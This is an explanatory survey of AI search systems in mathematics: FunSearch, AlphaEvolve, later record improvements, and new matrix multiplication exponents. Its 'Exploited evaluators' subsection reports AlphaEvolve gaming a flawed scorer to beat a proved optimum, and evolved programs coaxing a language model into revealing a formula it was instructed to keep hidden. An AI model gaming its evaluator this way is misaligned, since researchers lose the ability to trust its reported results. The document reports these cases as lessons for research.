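Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried FunSearch on three other problems. One concerns the Shannon capacity of a graph, which measures how much information a noisy channel can carry without error. For one graph built from an 11-point cycle, FunSearch found a set of 754 mutually distinguishable messages, beating the previous record of 748. *Improved lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles* later extended work on these graphs, and its 2026 release includes the constructions, generated programs and prompts. On the corners problem, which is related to the cap set problem, FunSearch raised two lower bounds, from 3.391 to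 3.421 and from 7 to 7.280.

The third problem was bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and must go into as few containers as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest container with room for it. FunSearch found rules that do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space for later items. On a simulated test with 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more containers than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the standard rule.

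In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released a new version of FunSearch for mathematicians without machine-learning expertise or large computers. They tested seven language models on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, with eight short runs for each. The largest cap set found had 448 points, the same size as the product of the 112-point set and the four-point set. Two of the cheapest models reached 448 at less than $1 a run, while GPT-4o cost $20 a run and reached only 397. No model reached 512, even though the program that builds a 512-point set had been public since 2023 and could have been in the models' training data.

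Longer runs did not help much either. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, eight short runs cost $4 in total and reached 379, while one long run cost $25 and reached 370. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may be too strongly influenced by its earlier programs, which are repeatedly included in its prompts. They recommend many short searches.

The researchers also looked for large sets of grid points with no three forming an isosceles triangle. The programs consistently favoured points near the edge of the grid. This makes sense because points that are far apart are less likely to be at equal distances, but the researchers had not thought of it before they saw the output. A program trained on a 9-by-9 grid also worked better than random choice on much larger grids. With a skeleton that removed points from a full grid instead of adding them to an empty one, the learned rankings did worse on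 average than random ones.

### Davis's criticism

News coverage of FunSearch was enthusiastic. Technology Review reported that Google DeepMind had used a language model to "crack" a famous unsolved problem, although the exact maximum size of a cap set is still unknown in every dimension above six. A post on the company's blog predicted contributions to pressing problems in science and engineering. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, argued in his review *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* that the excitement was unwarranted. He considered the mathematical results moderately interesting and the method one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics, though he noted that he was not an expert in the field.

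Davis's main objection is to the language model's narrow role, which is to receive two functions and write a similar one, about a million times, without seeing the larger program. He points out that a system with superhuman mathematical ability would have no opportunity to use it there. He overstates this slightly when he writes that the model never learns which problem it is working on, since a comment in the published priority function mentions the cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues agree with the substance of his objection, and describe the model as a source of varied programs that makes little use of the problem's context.

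The experiment with random edits is a partial answer. Davis obtained more detailed figures from the team, which show that the language model was much faster. In the best run on the 3,003-string problem, the starting function was 1,161 strings short. After 840 calls to the model the shortfall was 468, after 88,548 calls it was 75, and after about 1.7 million calls the set was complete. Random edits needed more than a million attempts to bring the shortfall within 800. The model's knowledge of how people write code was evidently useful, even if the model did no mathematical reasoning.

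Davis also asked whether reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaZero, would have worked as well. Alhussein Fawzi, one of FunSearch's developers, replied that the team had first tried it on constructions directly, and that it had not worked well on large problems. They had not tried it on programs. Davis also wanted to know how many problems the team had tested without success. The paper does not report this number, so the four published problems give little indication of how often the method works.

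Davis was most impressed by the discovery of the symmetry, for which he gives 99.99% of the credit to Ellenberg, a co-author of the paper and a leading expert on cap sets. That seems too severe, since Ellenberg was reading a program that had singled out a rare kind of solution. But the program did not identify the symmetry as important or use it to redesign the search. Davis's forecast for the method has held up less well, because Google DeepMind developed the method into AlphaEvolve and other researchers have used both the method and its results.

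### Records since 2023

FunSearch's record in eight dimensions still stood in November 2026, but its other cap set records had fallen.

| Quantity | Before FunSearch | FunSearch | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known cap set, 8 dimensions | 496 | 512 | 512 |
| Largest known cap set, 9 dimensions | 1,082 | 1,082 | 1,104 |
| Lower bound on the capacity | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | 2.2292 |

The first improvement to the capacity bound came from another search system built on language models, described in *X-evolve* (2025). It found an admissible set of 1,270,863 strings of 27 digits each. The set was more than five times as large as FunSearch's, but it raised the bound only to 2.2203.

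Later progress came from new ways of combining sets. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that every cap set leads to another, in some higher dimension, with a larger factor per dimension. Products of a single cap set therefore cannot give the exact capacity. Their method would improve the 2.2203 record only in the 452nd decimal place, so its value is theoretical. Eric Naslund then announced a bound of 2.22175. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, raised it to 2.2292. This improves on FunSearch's bound by about four times as much as FunSearch improved on Tyrrell's.

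Lu's construction uses the 512-point set. Deleting one coordinate makes 160 pairs of its points coincide in seven dimensions. Lu builds larger seven-dimensional sets, which may contain lines, around the 160 resulting points. A repeated construction that adds 1,000 dimensions at each stage then combines these sets into a final set that contains no lines.

Holden holds the nine-dimensional record, set in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026), which also raised the record in 11 dimensions from 5,504 to 5,744 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with exploratory computations, code and the manuscript. The paper also derives the 512-point set from the Hill cap, which explains the resemblance that the FunSearch team had noticed.

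The derivation sorts the Hill cap's 112 points by their last two coordinates. Swapping 1 and 2 in both coordinates leaves the cap unchanged, so positions related by this swap hold identical groups of points. Holden replaces the two coordinates with four and copies the groups into new positions. The 16 points at position (0, 0) appear eight times. The other 96 points form pairs of identical groups, and replacing each pair with eight copies of the group quadruples their number. The total is 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512, and a change of coordinates turns the result into FunSearch's set. The same procedure converts a known 236-point set in seven dimensions into a 1,104-point set in nine dimensions, the new record.

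### The criteria applied to FunSearch

The 512-point set was new in 2023, but its key idea is less clearly new. Holden's derivation uses the Hill cap and classical methods of combining sets, so the result is closer to recombination than to a new concept. However, nobody had published that derivation before FunSearch found the set, and the connection is much easier to look for once the answer is known. The symmetry of admissible sets is more plausibly a new idea, though people formulated it after reading the program.

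The evidence that people could not have found these results on their own is weak. Specialists had worked on large cap sets for decades without finding one with 512 points in eight dimensions, and the solver comparison suggests that ordinary software would have struggled with the larger admissible sets. But no one gave a conventional search the same symmetry or tested one on the 512-point set with a similar computing budget. The short route from the Hill cap to that set also suggests that a person could have found it by trying the right construction. Holden's work is imperfect evidence of what people could do alone, since he had help from a much stronger model.

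FunSearch produced new and useful mathematics, but its cap set results are not a discovery leap. They have some significance because Lu and Holden both built on the 512-point set. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) calls it a meaningful contribution to a problem that mathematicians value. Terence Tao once described the cap set problem as perhaps his favourite open question, but Davis notes that the main issue Tao raised was whether cap sets could fill a fixed share of the grid in every dimension. Ellenberg and Gijswijt had already settled that. A slightly better lower bound is closer to Epoch AI's lowest tier, whose example is an improved bound for certain Ramsey numbers.

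## AlphaEvolve: improved packings and other numerical records

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. It gives its language model much more information than FunSearch did. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems and beat the best known construction on about a fifth of them. Most of the gains were small, and people or other programs have since improved on several of the new constructions.

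### What changed from FunSearch

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model rewrites | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Contents of a prompt | Earlier functions | Earlier programs, their scores and output, instructions, and research papers if the user supplies them |
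| Programs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

The most important change from FunSearch for mathematics was that an AlphaEvolve program usually searches for the answer instead of building it directly. The program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is that of the best construction it finds.

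This makes better use of the language model, because asking it for a program is slow and expensive, while testing a construction often takes very little computation. One request can therefore start a search through millions of possibilities. That probably explains much of the fall from millions of programs to thousands, which Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, called remarkable and unexpected. Early programs make large gains from a random start, later ones fine-tune a nearly finished construction, and a record may come from running several in sequence.

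The disadvantage of a search program is that it reveals little about why its answer is good. People found a new symmetry through FunSearch's short priority functions, but with AlphaEvolve they usually have to study the construction itself. To look for a general pattern, Georgiev and colleagues used a different setting, in which one program must produce a construction of any requested size and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes.

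### One candidate's path through the loop

Suppose a researcher wants to fit 593 equal spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, each touching it and none overlapping. Comments in the starting program mark the parts the model may change. Georgiev and colleagues used an evaluator that adds up the overlaps between spheres, so a total of zero means a valid arrangement.

AlphaEvolve picks one program from its database to improve and a few others as inspiration. It sends the language model their code and scores, along with a description of the problem. The model replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage from the program to be improved and the text that should replace it. For example, an edit might replace random movements of the spheres with movements that push apart the pairs that overlap most.

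The system applies the edits and runs the new program on a quick test. If the program crashes or does badly, the system drops it. Otherwise the program goes on to harder tests and finally to a full run, where it starts from the best arrangement so far. If it reduces the total overlap, its arrangement becomes the new starting point. The system also stores the program and its score in the database, which uses islands like FunSearch's.

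### Which parts mattered

Novikov and colleagues removed components of AlphaEvolve one at a time and averaged the results over three runs. Performance on a matrix multiplication task fell with each of five changes: always starting from the original program, leaving background information out of the prompt, stopping the model from improving its own instructions, limiting edits to one function, and using only a small model. They tested only the first two changes on kissing numbers, which count the spheres that fit around a central one, and both made the results worse. The evidence for stronger models and whole-file editing therefore comes only from the matrix multiplication task.

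Georgiev and colleagues found that a stronger model was not always worth its price. On an inequality about functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but cost roughly 1/15 as much per unit of input and 1/30 as much per unit of output. Many runs with the cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, perhaps because a weaker model adds variety.

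### The first test: more than 50 problems

AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%, always starting from a simple or random construction. Some of the known constructions are probably optimal, so a match may be the best possible result. The same paper reported an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

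Davis counted improvements on 13 mathematical problems: seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. He objected that Google DeepMind had described only those 13 and had not said how much human time, computing power or trial and error they had required.

#### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

In two dimensions, six coins fit around a seventh. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) traces the three-dimensional question to 1694, when David Gregory put it to Isaac Newton. Newton thought the answer was 12 and Gregory suspected 13. Newton was right, but the proof came only in 1953. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

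AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593 by finding 593 points with whole-number coordinates. The two closest points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin. In the triangle formed by any two of the points and the origin, no side is therefore longer than the one between the two points, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees. Equal spheres that touch a central sphere do not overlap if their directions differ by at least 60 degrees, so each point gives the direction of one sphere.

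The same test works for Newton's 12 spheres, using the 12 points that have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each point is √2 from the origin, and the closest pairs are also √2 apart. For the 593 points, a computer can check all 175,528 pairs in exact arithmetic.

The proved upper bound is 868, so the extra sphere closed about 0.36% of the gap. Davis was more interested in Mikhail Ganzhinov's study of highly symmetric arrangements, which had set the previous record as well as records in 10 and 14 dimensions. He thought such theory was more likely than a numerical search to lead to further results, but stressed that he was not an expert.

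#### Twelve hexagons in a larger hexagon

Another problem is to fit 12 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. The best previous arrangement needed an outer hexagon with sides of length 4, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.942. The small hexagons cover about 77% of the large one, up from 75%. For 11 hexagons, AlphaEvolve reduced the side length from 3.943 to 3.931.

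This is a larger relative gain than the extra sphere, but it's hard to say how much smaller the outer hexagon could get. The total area of the 12 hexagons rules out an outer side below 3.464, and the true minimum is probably well above that because regular hexagons rarely fill a larger one without gaps.

#### Erdős's minimum overlap problem

The problem is to split the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size. Subtracting every number in the second set from every number in the first gives a list of differences, and the goal is to make the most common difference occur as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice. The sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} are better because they give −2, −1, 1 and 2 once each.

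For large *n*, the most common difference in the best division occurs about *Cn* times, and the problem is to find the constant *C*. A step function can approximate a division, with each step giving the share of numbers in one stretch of the list that belong to the first set. Every such function gives an upper bound on *C*. Earlier work had placed *C* between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924, closing about 0.15% of the gap.

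### The larger study of 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner published a study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The study addressed part of Davis's criticism because it included failures, as well as problems they had tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it for several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

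Researchers using an earlier AI-assisted search had found 110 points in a 64-by-64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. They suspected that 112 were possible, but months of attempts had failed. Georgiev and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve to look for a nearly symmetric set with most of its points near the edge of the grid, and after a few days it found one with 112 points. AlphaEvolve also packed 11 unit cubes into a cube with a side length of 2.895, down from 2.912.

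AlphaEvolve's results often depended on expert advice. A difference basis is a set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to some limit, and the aim is to use as few integers as possible. Without help, AlphaEvolve could not improve on 2.6571, the best bound on the constant that measures this. After the researchers showed it code for a classical construction called a Singer difference set, it reached 2.6390. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions, although starting a run may take only a few hours.

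AlphaEvolve fell far short of known results on some problems. One problem asks for a long sequence of 1s and −1s in which, for every *d*, the running sum of every *d*th term, starting from the *d*th, stays between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached about 200 on its own and 380 after a hint about the structure of good sequences. In a problem about sums and differences, it missed a simple high-dimensional construction and reached a bound of about 1.21 instead of the known 1.2715. Searches for counterexamples to several conjectures found none, which is weak evidence either way because those conjectures may be true.

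#### Exploited evaluators

In one test, Georgiev and colleagues used the solved problem of finding the fewest triangles a graph can have when it contains a given share of all possible edges. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of edges against triangles. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and gave higher scores for smaller areas underneath.

The true boundary consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc passes through impossible values. AlphaEvolve exploited this by its choice of points and scored better than the proved optimum. The researchers replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold between points, and the search then approached the correct curve. The error was immediately apparent because the optimum was already known, a check that is unavailable for open problems.

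In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to the function and instructions not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve developed questions that made the model repeat the formula in its answer. Restricting the answers to yes or no prevented this, though the model still answered many questions incorrectly.

#### Patterns that led to proofs

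The study's most useful results for theory came from constructions that people could interpret. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every grid point lies on a line whose other points are all in the set. AlphaEvolve built small Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that Google's Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and some random choices, which gave a better construction than AlphaEvolve's and improved on the best known result in three or more dimensions.

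The arithmetic Kakeya problem concerns how unpredictable different combinations of two random numbers are. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on one constant in the problem from 1.61226 to 1.668. When the researchers asked it to handle hundreds of related cases, it produced probability distributions that resembled bell curves. This shape led Tao to a theorem describing how the constant behaves across an infinite family of cases. He proved the upper-bound half of the theorem with existing methods.

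AlphaEvolve's output also exposed a human mistake. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by ruling out the others. Its results suggested that some of the others also worked. The researchers had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero. Their limiting case used real roots of equal size, and an odd number of these, such as 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1, cannot add up to zero. They conjectured two corrected inequalities, which Tang later proved.

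### What happened to the records

| Quantity | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, lower bound | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Side of a hexagon holding 12 unit hexagons | 4.000 | 3.942 | Refined by Johann Schellhorn |
| Minimum overlap constant, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | Still 0.380924 in November 2025 |
| Exponent comparing sums and differences, lower bound | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077 |
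| Flatness constant for a function combined with itself, lower bound | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.961 |

An updated table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (2024) gives 604 spheres for 11 dimensions, which beats AlphaEvolve's record of 593. *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016) listed 582, and the record had risen to 592 before AlphaEvolve added one.

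Schellhorn analysed the hexagon packings and noticed that AlphaEvolve had left one slightly asymmetric, a flaw that a person would probably have corrected. On the sums and differences problem, people returned to the methods behind the earlier record and soon made a larger gain than AlphaEvolve had. Other researchers improved its circle packings in the later decimal places, and a brief new AlphaEvolve run then beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues commented that further gains on circle packing depend largely on how much computing people are willing to pay for.

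Another problem is to write *N*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, as a product of *N* whole-number factors with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on a published program's results for 20 values of *N*. Mathematicians then calculated the exact answers with integer programming, a standard optimization method for problems with whole-number variables. AlphaEvolve had reached the optimum in only ten of the 20 cases.

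AlphaEvolve did better on the flatness constant. Boyer and Li raised its 0.8962 to 0.901564 with gradient-based optimization, which repeatedly adjusts a function in the direction that improves it fastest. Georgiev and colleagues then restarted their search, which also found gradient methods, added further techniques, and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. On a related inequality, Damek Davis (not the critic Ernest Davis) tried several optimization methods and could not beat AlphaEvolve's bound of 1.5032.

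### Open copies and simple baselines

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but other researchers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found two simpler methods competitive with ShinkaEvolve, another open system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended before AlphaEvolve appeared. The comparison included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so it cannot rank the methods precisely.

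*Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) used OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS model on nine AlphaEvolve problems. With 5,000 samples, its method matched or beat the bounds found by two open baselines on every problem. This does not show that it would beat AlphaEvolve. Together, the three papers suggest that success depends more on a good model and a well-formulated problem than on the details of the evolutionary loop.

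Reproducing a record is easier than setting one, however, because the researchers know what score is possible. Georgiev and colleagues, for example, asked AlphaEvolve for Nikodym sets in certain two-dimensional grids. Without hints, it fell well short of the best known size. When they told it only what size was possible, it made rapid progress and eventually matched that size.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

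A similar race took place in number theory in 2026. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*, where *A* and *B* are rational numbers (whole numbers or fractions) and the curve has no sharp points or crossings. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where *x* and *y* are also rational. Jennifer Park of Ohio State University told Quanta Magazine that finding such points is among the oldest problems in mathematics.

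Known rational points on the curve can be used to find new ones. For example, the curve *y*² = *x*³ − 2 contains the point (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent line at that point meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), another rational point. Repeating such steps produces infinitely many. The rank, which is 1 for this curve, is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the rational points in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions.

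Nobody knows whether the ranks of elliptic curves can be arbitrarily large. Noam Elkies set a record of 28 in 2006, and it stood for 18 years until a curve of rank at least 29 replaced it, as Diehl recounts in *New Rank 29 Elliptic Curve*. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, that AI-assisted searches had raised the record to at least 32 since August. That is a striking gain for a few months, but the searches extended a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006.

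### The criteria applied to the numerical records

The new constructions relied mostly on existing ideas. AlphaEvolve's programs combined standard search and optimization techniques to suit particular problems, and the elliptic curve searches reused a known technique. The arithmetic Kakeya theorem and the improved Nikodym sets are closer to new ideas, although people had to recognize the patterns and turn them into mathematics.

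Few of the records look beyond what people could have found. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. Most of the later improvements support that view, because people and conventional methods beat several of the records soon after publication. The best counterexample is the 112-point grid set, which capable researchers had tried for months to find, although they had already guessed the right size and AlphaEvolve used advice drawn from their earlier constructions.

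The individual records also have limited significance. One more sphere, or a change in the sixth decimal place of a constant, gives mathematicians little information about the true value, and such results belong in or below Epoch AI's lowest tier. The high-rank curves probably interest more mathematicians, because they bear on the major open question of whether ranks are bounded. AlphaEvolve contributed more by making this kind of search practical for dozens of problems at once, and by occasionally producing an example from which people could prove a theorem, but none of these results, separately or together, amounts to a discovery leap.

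## Matrix multiplication: from one saved multiplication to the exact exponent

AlphaEvolve's best-known record is an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, simulation and machine learning. In November 2026, OpenAI released an answer to the larger question of how fast the amount of computation must grow as the matrices get bigger, and many researchers had expected a different answer.

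### Strassen's seven products

Each entry of a matrix product combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second:

```
| a  b |     | e  f |     | ae + bg    af + bh |
| c  d |  ×  | g  h |  =  | ce + dg    cf + dh |
```

This takes eight multiplications, and the same method takes *n*³ for two *n*×*n* matrices. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight were necessary (Quanta Magazine (2021)). He found that seven are enough:

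```
p1 = (a + d)(e + h)        p5 = (a + b)h
p2 = (c + d)e              p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
p3 = a(f − h)              p7 = (b − d)(g + h)
p4 = d(g − e)

ae + bg = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7        af + bh = p3 + p5
ce + dg = p2 + p4                  cf + dh = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6
```

For example, p3 + p5 is *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh*. The unwanted *ah* cancels and leaves *af* + *bh*.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it is not worthwhile for single numbers. It becomes useful when the letters in its formulas stand for matrices, because adding matrices takes much less computation than multiplying them. The matrix products *XY* and *YX* are usually different, but the formulas still work because they never reverse the order of a product.

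Strassen's method multiplies two 4×4 matrices by dividing each into four 2×2 blocks. It needs seven products of blocks, and each of those needs seven products of numbers, so the total is 49 instead of the usual 64. Every further doubling of the size multiplies the count by seven, so multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes about *n*^(log₂7) ≈ *n*^2.807 multiplications. The additions affect only the constant factor, not the exponent.

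A scheme that multiplies *m*×*m* matrices with *r* products gives an exponent of log*ₘr*. For 4×4 matrices, 49 products give log₄49 ≈ 2.807, the same as Strassen's original scheme, and 48 give log₄48 ≈ 2.792. For matrices with about a million rows, which can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks ten times in succession, using 48 products instead of 49 saves about 19% of the multiplications.

### Tensor rank

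Researchers describe these schemes with a three-dimensional table called a tensor. For 2×2 matrices, the four entries of the first matrix label one side of the table, the four entries of the second label another, and the four entries of the answer label the third. A cell contains 1 if the product of its two input entries is a term in its answer entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1.

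Each product in a scheme also has a table, in which every cell is the product of three weights, one from each side. For p5, the entries *a* and *b* have weight 1 in the first matrix, *h* has weight 1 in the second, the top two answers have weights −1 and 1, and all other weights are 0. Strassen's seven tables add up to the matrix multiplication tensor. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it, so it is also the smallest number of products that a scheme of this kind can use. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that six products are not enough for 2×2 matrices, so the rank of the 2×2 tensor is exactly seven.

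The tensor for 4×4 matrices has 4,096 cells. A computer can check a proposed scheme almost instantly by adding up its tables, but finding one with 48 products means choosing 2,304 weights, and nobody knows a fast general method for computing the rank of a three-dimensional table.

### From 49 products to 48

In 2022, Google DeepMind turned this search into a game. Its program AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero, did not use a language model. It started with the tensor, subtracted one simple table at each move, and tried to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. For 4×4 matrices it found a scheme with 47 products, but the scheme works only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0 and unwanted terms that appear twice therefore cancel. AlphaTensor also reduced the binary count for 5×5 matrices to 96, and within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced it to 95.

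AlphaEvolve instead evolved programs that search for schemes by numerical optimization. It tried 54 combinations of matrix sizes, matching the lowest known number of multiplications for 38 and improving on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Its scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers usually takes three or four multiplications of real numbers, so the scheme offered little advantage for matrices of real numbers.

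Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon removed this limitation by using a symmetry of the tensor to convert AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with rational weights. *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in an online catalogue, lists two further variants from 2026 that also use 48 products. One reduces the total number of operations, including additions, to about 7.4*n*^2.792. The other takes about 9.2*n*^2.792 operations but is more accurate.

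Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve's scheme the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting for 56 years. That is correct for schemes that work recursively, but people already knew how to multiply two 4×4 matrices of numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications. Winograd had published this identity in 1968:

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂

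The right-hand side has three products instead of two, but *x*₁*x*₂ depends only on the row and *y*₁*y*₂ only on the column, so an algorithm can calculate each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the result needs two new products, and each of the four rows and four columns also needs two, for a total of 32 + 16 = 48. Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46 in 1970.

Winograd's identity assumes that *x*₂*y*₂ equals *y*₂*x*₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. It therefore does not work on blocks, and it does not lower the exponent as Strassen's method does. AlphaEvolve's advance was to save a multiplication without that assumption.

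Nobody has found a recursive scheme with 47 products for ordinary or complex numbers, and the catalogue still listed 48 as the best known count in November 2026. Epoch AI includes the problem in its FrontierMath collection as *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* and rates it Moderately Interesting, the lowest tier. Epoch AI thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum, but warns that a larger computer search might find 47 without mathematical insight.

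### The exponent before October 2026

Theorists are usually more interested in very large matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of *n* that an algorithm's operation count can approach as the matrices grow. It is at least 2, because the product has *n*² entries. Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that ω is 2, and that finding ω is equivalent to understanding how the rank of the matrix multiplication tensor behaves for large matrices.

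| Date | Upper bound on ω | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.8074 | Strassen |
| 1987 | 2.3755 | Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | Josh Alman and five co-authors |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Google DeepMind, with AlphaEvolve |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

The 48-product scheme gives an exponent of 2.792, well above the record. François Le Gall, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements to the record since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain.

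Most improvements to the upper bound on the exponent came from Strassen's laser method. It starts with an efficient scheme for a different tensor, combines many copies, and sets some variables to zero so that separate matrix products remain. Deciding which variables to keep is a large optimization problem. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to help design a better optimizer for the problem as Alman and his co-authors had formulated it. This lowered the bound by 0.000162. For matrices with a million rows, that would save about 0.2% of the operations if nothing else changed.

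In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and Le Gall proved that even broad generalizations of the usual laser-method approach could not bring the exponent below about 2.3078.

### A faster method from polynomials

OpenAI's October release included an algorithm with exponent 9/4 (2.25). Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists it among the results formalized in Lean. The method starts from polynomial multiplication. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) isolates the main idea and turns it into an explicit algorithm.

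Suppose that a polynomial *A* has to multiply three others, *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃. Instead of doing this directly, calculate only *A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) and *A*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃), where *z* is the variable. Then multiply the second result by *z* and add it to the first:

*A*(*P*₁ − *zP*₂) + *zA*(*P*₂ − *zP*₃) = *AP*₁ − *z*²*AP*₃

The terms with *P*₂ cancel. If the polynomials are short enough, *AP*₁ and *z*²*AP*₃ contain different powers of *z*, so the algorithm can read off both. It then adds *zAP*₃ to the result of the second calculation, *AP*₂ − *zAP*₃, to get *AP*₂.

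Two multiplications have produced three products, but *P*₁ − *zP*₂ has one more coefficient than *P*₁, and this extra length cancels out the gain. With a longer chain of polynomials, the sum has a gap of unused powers between its two ends, and OpenAI's construction fills this gap with part of another product, *AQ*. It adds one coefficient of *Q*, multiplied by a symbol ε, to each polynomial in a position already in use, so the polynomials do not get longer. Dividing the terms in the gap by ε gives that part of *AQ*, and dropping all terms with ε gives the other products.

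In this way, *c* multiplications give *c* + 2 outputs, while the inputs become longer by a factor of about 1 + 3/*c*. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and converts the result into a scheme like Strassen's for a very large matrix. For any fixed *c*, the exponent can be as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, which is lower than the August record. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261. As *c* grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4. The algorithm has no practical use because its constant factors are enormous.

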